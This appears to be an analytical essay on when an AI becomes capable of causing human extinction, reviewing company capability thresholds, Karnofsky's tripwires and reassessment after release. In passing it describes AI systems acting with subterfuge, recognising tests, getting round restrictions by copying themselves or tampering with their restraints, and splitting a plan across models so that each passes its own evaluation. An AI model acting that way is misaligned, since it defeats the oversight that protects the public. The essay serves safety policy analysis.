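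The author admitted that all this assumes killing everyone is possible without a superintelligence, which roughly means that a very small team of human experts could already do it in theory. RAND's study gives some reason to doubt that assumption. According to the post, no such team has done it because hardly anyone has both the skill and the desire. If that is right, an AI could be dangerous just by giving the skill to people who already have the desire.

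### What people could supply instead

Readers of the post thought it required too much of the AI. One, avturchin, pointed out that the AI wouldn't need to act if suicidal people or a sect acted for it. Another wrote that the AI needn't be an agent, or accept extermination as a goal, as long as a person could use it to form a plan that led to extinction.

Each thing the readers took away from the AI has to come from somewhere else.

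| What the AI no longer needs | What the world must then contain |
|---|---|
| The ability to act | People, robots or laboratories that will carry out the plan |
| The goal of extinction | Someone who has that goal and can use the AI |
| The persistence to work through many steps | Someone who keeps the project going after setbacks |

An AI whose helpers are willing to die could kill everyone with less skill than one whose helpers want to live. A third reader asked why the helpers would have to be suicidal if the AI could protect them as well. The answer was that an AI able to protect them would have to be more complex, and that if the protection worked, not everyone would be dead.

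After these changes the AI only has to do the design, and people could help with that too. The more they help, the less the AI has to do. So a minimum viable exterminator can only be defined for a given state of the world, and T(w) stands for that minimum.

The author expected failed attempts to come first. An AI with a poor understanding of the world would choose a method that didn't work, fail to persuade anyone, lose track of its goal or get caught. If people noticed these attempts, governments might regulate autonomous systems before any AI could kill everyone.

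How much warning people get depends on how likely each attempt is to succeed. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *v* the chance that people notice a failure. If attempts are independent and continue until one succeeds or people notice one, the chance of a success without any warning is

s / (s + v(1 − s)).

If people notice one failed attempt in ten, the chance that an attempt succeeds before they notice a failure is 9% when *s*, each attempt's chance of success, is 1%. It is 53% when *s* is 10%, and 91% when *s* is 50%. One in ten may not be too pessimistic, since Japanese police did not test their samples from Aum's building until after the subway attack. The author's argument also relies on early systems overestimating their chances. An AI that correctly predicted it would probably fail could wait, leaving no failures for people to notice.

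### The thresholds that AI companies use

AI companies have more practical definitions. A *developer threshold* is a capability level at which a company promises stronger safeguards. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four such thresholds, and all of them mention something besides the model.

| Anthropic's threshold | What the AI can do | What else the definition mentions |
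|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon (CB-1) | Significantly help people make and use them | Users with basic technical training, such as a science degree |
| New types of chemical or biological weapon (CB-2) | Replace scarce expertise at every stage | A well-resourced team, a shortage of experts, and the AI of 2023 |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Act with moderate independence and subterfuge | People's reliance on the AI and its access to sensitive assets |
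| Automated research | Replace Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress | The cost of replacing them, and the pace without AI's help |

None of the four is an extinction threshold. CB-2 covers weapons that could be at least as harmful as COVID-19, which killed well under 1% of humanity.

In the second definition, Anthropic describes the user in unusual detail, as a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The model crosses the threshold if it lets such a team do what, with only the AI models of 2023, would require one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. The fixed date is sensible because if Anthropic compared each new model with its current rivals, every company could say that its own model added little.

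But the definition assumes that expertise is the main barrier to making such weapons. If laboratories became easier to use and suppliers stopped checking orders, a model just below CB-2 would become more dangerous in the hands of a team with some expertise of its own. It would still be classed below CB-2, because it would be no better at replacing a specialist.

Other definitions compare AI with what is already available. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, an early review of company policies, criticised a tentative Anthropic threshold that compared the risk of misuse with AI to the risk without it. A drawback of such a relative threshold is that it rises with the risk that exists without AI. If the spread of laboratories made attacks without AI twice as likely, an AI would have to add twice as much danger to reach the threshold.

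Anthropic's third threshold comes closest to treating danger as the result of both the AI and its surroundings. The policy calls its list "capability or usage" thresholds, and whether a model meets this one depends largely on how it is used. An unchanged model could meet it if an AI company let the model train its successors and trusted it to check their safety. Anthropic expects the problem to arise first inside AI companies and possibly later in governments.

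The fourth depends on outside conditions. In July, Anthropic clarified that AI could speed up research dramatically without crossing the threshold if other factors slowed research enough to keep the overall pace unchanged. For example, if AI doubled the pace of research while a chip shortage halved it, the threshold would not be crossed. It might then be crossed when the shortage ended, even if the AI had not changed.

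OpenAI's definitions have also mentioned users. The first version of its policy, from December 2023, covered a model that gave anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, "meaningfully improved assistance" in creating a biological or similar threat. "Improved" implies a comparison with other sources of help, but the definition didn't specify them. Google's 2024 wording was more explicit, comparing what a non-expert could do with AI to what they could do by "other means". In April 2025 OpenAI reduced its four risk levels to two, High and Critical, according to Longterm Wiki, and applied them to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI's ability to improve itself.

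### How Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and treated it as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier, and shared several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. These weaknesses limited how well Opus 5.5 could stand in for a scarce expert. Anthropic released it with the same extra biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5.

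In June, Anthropic called its decision that Mythos 5 was below the CB-2 threshold "much less clear" than earlier ones, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The definition of CB-2 had changed only weeks before. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old definition was about helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic described the new one as a clarification.

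In November, Anthropic also put the newer Mythos 5.2 below CB-2. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Teams used the model on difficult scientific projects for up to 16 hours. Graders estimated that reproducing their work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no team's proposal scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model overestimated how original its ideas were and cited research that was only superficially relevant.

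Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but wanted to know what result would have led to the opposite one. This complaint is serious because if nobody states beforehand what score would count as crossing the threshold, a company can decide after each modest improvement that it still isn't enough.

He had raised a different question about Opus 5. Anthropic judged it to be about as capable as its Mythos models in the relevant areas, and therefore also below the thresholds those models had not crossed. In *Claude Opus 5*, he accepted this reasoning provided someone had checked whether Opus 5 being half the price and somewhat faster changed the answer. It might, because a cheaper model lets a group with a fixed budget make more attempts, and lets more groups make them.

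### Karnofsky's tripwires

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, tried to explain where to set the thresholds in *if-then commitments*. These are promises that if a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and that the company will delay the model if they aren't. That capability is called the *tripwire*. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had already published early versions of such policies, but hadn't explained how they chose their thresholds.

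Karnofsky proposed six tripwires. Two covered help with chemical and biological weapons, one for a non-expert and the other for a moderately resourced state. Two covered cyberattacks, and the last two covered cheap mass persuasion and automated AI research. He looked for dangers with a real chance of doing more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial chance of doing more than $10 billion. Both thresholds are also far below extinction.

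His method partly accounts for how people would respond, because he excluded capabilities whose harm society could limit in time. For example, AI might be very useful for fraud, but early cases would prompt banks to improve their detection, perhaps with the same AI, before the losses grew too large. Excluding fraud therefore depends on the banks as well as on the AI. If banks became unable to keep up, fraud might belong on the list.

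He also assumed that an AI would act like a remote worker, who can write code, talk and use the internet but can't do anything that requires a body. This was reasonable for a list of dangers that might arrive soon, but it means his tripwires leave out an AI that becomes dangerous because robots are available to it.

Karnofsky's most useful idea was the *limit eval*, the hardest test of a capability that anyone could practically run. For example, an AI could guide an amateur through all of a safe task that is as difficult as making a weapon of mass destruction. The trial with novices came fairly close to this for some laboratory skills. If a model passes a limit eval, Karnofsky thinks people should treat the danger as a strong possibility, because they have no harder test that could rule it out. He accepts that a model could pass in a controlled setting and still add little risk in the real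 world.

Anthropic has since moved away from simple if-then commitments. In its February 2026 rewrite, it separated what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that companies make a strong argument that their systems are safe, and doesn't give a fixed list of safeguards for future capabilities.

Under Anthropic's present policy, what it promises to do about a highly capable model now depends on its competitors as well as on the model's capabilities. If Anthropic has a significant lead, it commits to delaying the model until it has made such an argument. If all its competitors have strong safety measures, it commits to matching their safety. Neither promise applies if a competitor is close behind and lacks strong measures, although the company says it may still pause.

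### Why the first such AI is hard to name in advance

A developer tests a model at a particular time and with particular tools, and makes assumptions about the world in which people will use it. The test cannot include robots that nobody has built yet. In 2026, several evaluations that developers believed were isolated turned out to be connected to real systems, so testers were sometimes wrong even about what a model could reach during the test.

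A margin of safety can make up for some of this. Suppose a model is *m* points below the extinction threshold on some scale of capability, and the threshold falls by *d* points a year as the world changes. The margin lasts

m / d

years. A margin of 12 points is enough for a model that people will use for three years if the threshold falls by 4 points a year. If they use it for five, they will still be using it when it becomes extinction-capable. No retraining is necessary, and the developer's original test results could all have been correct.

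A company that runs a model on its own computers can add safeguards or retire the model when its capability gets too close to the threshold for causing extinction. It can't do either with openly released weights, because people keep their own copies. Open models trail the best closed ones by only months, so they soon gain the same dangerous capabilities, and people may use them for decades. Unless the threshold eventually stops falling, no safety margin is large enough for a model people can use indefinitely. People can also give an open model better tools or train it further, so its capability can rise while the threshold falls.

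Because the capability to cause human extinction depends on the state of the world, even the phrase "the first AI" is misleading. If automated laboratories and robots spread quickly, several models might gain it in the same month. Some could be years old, and the newest model might not be among them if its abilities didn't suit whatever had changed.

Tests of one copy of a model are weak evidence of what many copies could do. *Minimum Viable Exterminator* described any one simple agent as very unlikely to succeed, but predicted that hundreds of thousands would be running within five years, so one might get lucky.

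Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If there is a 90% chance that a gap in the model's knowledge makes every copy fail, adding copies cannot raise the chance of success above 10%. Adding copies helps most when failure is due to bad luck or when the copies can divide up the work. The number of copies depends on how many computers the world has and who pays for them.

Combining different models could help more, since one may be strong where another is weak. The post describes a hypothetical agent that passes some of its tasks to less friendly models. For illustration, suppose a plan has two steps. One model has a 90% chance of completing the first and a 1% chance of completing the second, and another has the reverse. Each alone has a 0.9% chance of completing the plan, but together they have an 81% chance if each does the step it is better at. If different companies made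 the two models, each company could test its own model and correctly report that the model was nowhere near able to carry out the plan.

### The test nobody can run

The only direct test of whether an AI could kill everyone would be to let it try, which nobody should do. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) point out in *Extinction Risks from AI* that less direct experiments usually require building powerful AI, which adds to the risk of extinction if there is one. They therefore ask what a theoretical model of extinction would have to contain.

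Extinction-level Goodhart's Law is the hypothesis that almost any goal, if an AI pursued it to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. It is named after the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. The argument for it is that people can't specify their values perfectly, so a powerful AI would have reasons to take the world apart for resources. According to this argument, people need that world to live in, and any restrictions they put on the AI would fail.

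We can assess this argument only with a model that represents the things the argument is about. They compare this to a dispute over whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model in which the Moon stands still can't settle that dispute, however precise it is in other ways.

By the same reasoning, a model of extinction needs a world in which the AI can alter or dismantle almost anything and some outcome counts as everyone dying. It can't treat "harm" as a button the AI can press or not, because the difficulty is in specifying what harm is. It must also give the AI at least one way around restrictions, such as using other agents, copying itself, tampering with whatever restrains it or exploiting something its designers didn't know about. Finally, the model's makers must have tried to make it reasonably accurate.

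The real world meets all these conditions, but it is far too complicated for anyone to find the best strategy and prove that it is the best. The games and toy problems that people can solve leave out too much. A boat-racing video game, for example, contains nothing that could represent human extinction. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that any model good enough to be informative may be too complex to analyse, in which case current scientific methods couldn't detect the danger even if it were real.

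Some evidence can still be useful. Their conclusion is about rigorous proof and an AI with unlimited power to pursue its goal, whereas the extinction threshold concerns AIs of limited ability. They also accept that people could split the problem into parts and study each one, as laboratory trials, tests on simulated networks and experiments on persuasion do. But someone then has to combine the results, and the chance that a whole plan succeeds depends on how its steps affect one another.

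Finding the extinction threshold is in one respect harder than the problem Kovarik and colleagues study, which is what happens in the limit of extreme optimisation. Identifying the first AI able to kill everyone would mean finding the minimum ability needed, which requires quantitative estimates of the robots, laboratories, people and defences the AI would encounter.

### The case for fixed thresholds

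Companies still had reasons to set fixed thresholds. A company can test its own model, but it can't measure the whole world before every release. If a rule requires safeguards once a model passes a certain test, an auditor can check whether the company complied. Compliance is much easier to dispute when the rule requires safeguards to suit the state of the world. Fixed thresholds also give engineers something to prepare for, and Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop stronger safeguards.

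The thresholds can also work without anyone identifying the first AI able to cause extinction. They are set at much smaller disasters, on the scale of COVID-19, so AI should trigger safeguards long before it becomes able to kill everyone.

This is the strongest argument for them, but it holds only if the route to extinction passes through something on the list. An AI might be mediocre at biology but very good at taking control of robots, and so never reach CB-1. Anthropic's thresholds for misaligned AI and automated research might catch it, since the policy names robotics as a field where rapid automated progress could be dangerous. But Anthropic currently tests only for automation of AI research, reasoning that this is easier to measure and that faster AI research could quickly bring on the other dangers.

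Margins are also hard to measure. Anthropic's original policy called for a buffer between a model's tested abilities and the dangerous level, equivalent to a sixfold increase in training resources. The company dropped this in October 2024 because the science of testing wasn't advanced enough to determine how large the buffer should be. Anthropic (2026) said in February that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it liked.

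The same threshold, research at twice the normal pace, caused an argument in November. Mowshowitz reported that METR had estimated AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times, though with a different internal model from the one released. He thought Anthropic therefore could not be confident that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold. The threshold is of limited help when the estimates run from just below it to well above it.

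### Reassessing models as the world changes

The obvious remedy is to reassess models after release. Anthropic's policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models, including older ones. Each report must describe the dangers that remain after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, warns that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grow and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

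Between these reports, Anthropic publishes an extra analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal one poses significantly more risk. Both triggers are changes in AI, so a sudden spread of unchecked automated laboratories would not require an extra analysis and could go unexamined until the next scheduled report.

A reassessment needs to update the assumptions about who can use the model, what they can obtain and what would stop them. It doesn't have to repeat every test, because the old results may still be good evidence of the model's skill if the model hasn't changed. Repeating every test would also be slow, because the evidence on CB-2 depends heavily on work by human experts, as MCNAIR noted in a review of Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.1.

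That requires someone to track the outside conditions. The table lists at least one possible indicator for each condition that could lower the threshold.

| Condition | What to track |
|---|---|
| Robots | How many can do varied work, and how much of their own repair they do |
| Infrastructure | How many people AI's supply chain still needs, and in how many places |
| Laboratories | How many take instructions over a network without checking the customer |
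| Helpers | How many people do errands for AI agents, and how often they report suspicious ones |
| Defences | The share of DNA orders that suppliers screen, and how soon health agencies notice a new disease |

The robot industry already publishes yearly counts of robots, though these include little information about repairs. Cotra has proposed a map of the people AI still depends on. An indicator is most useful if people agree beforehand on what change will prompt a new assessment. For example, a developer could promise to redo its analysis whenever the number of general-purpose robots doubles, or when a large laboratory network opens to automated customers.

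Nobody can yet convert these indicators into a value for the threshold. Doubling the number of robots might lower the threshold a lot or hardly at all, depending on whether the robots can repair each other and how well their owners protect them. But the indicators can still show that an old judgement was based on conditions that have since changed.

After a bad result, the owner of a closed model can restrict it within days. For an open model, the remaining options are measures in the outside world, such as checking laboratory customers, securing robots or improving defences against disease. Governments and other companies control many of these measures, so they need to follow the indicators too.
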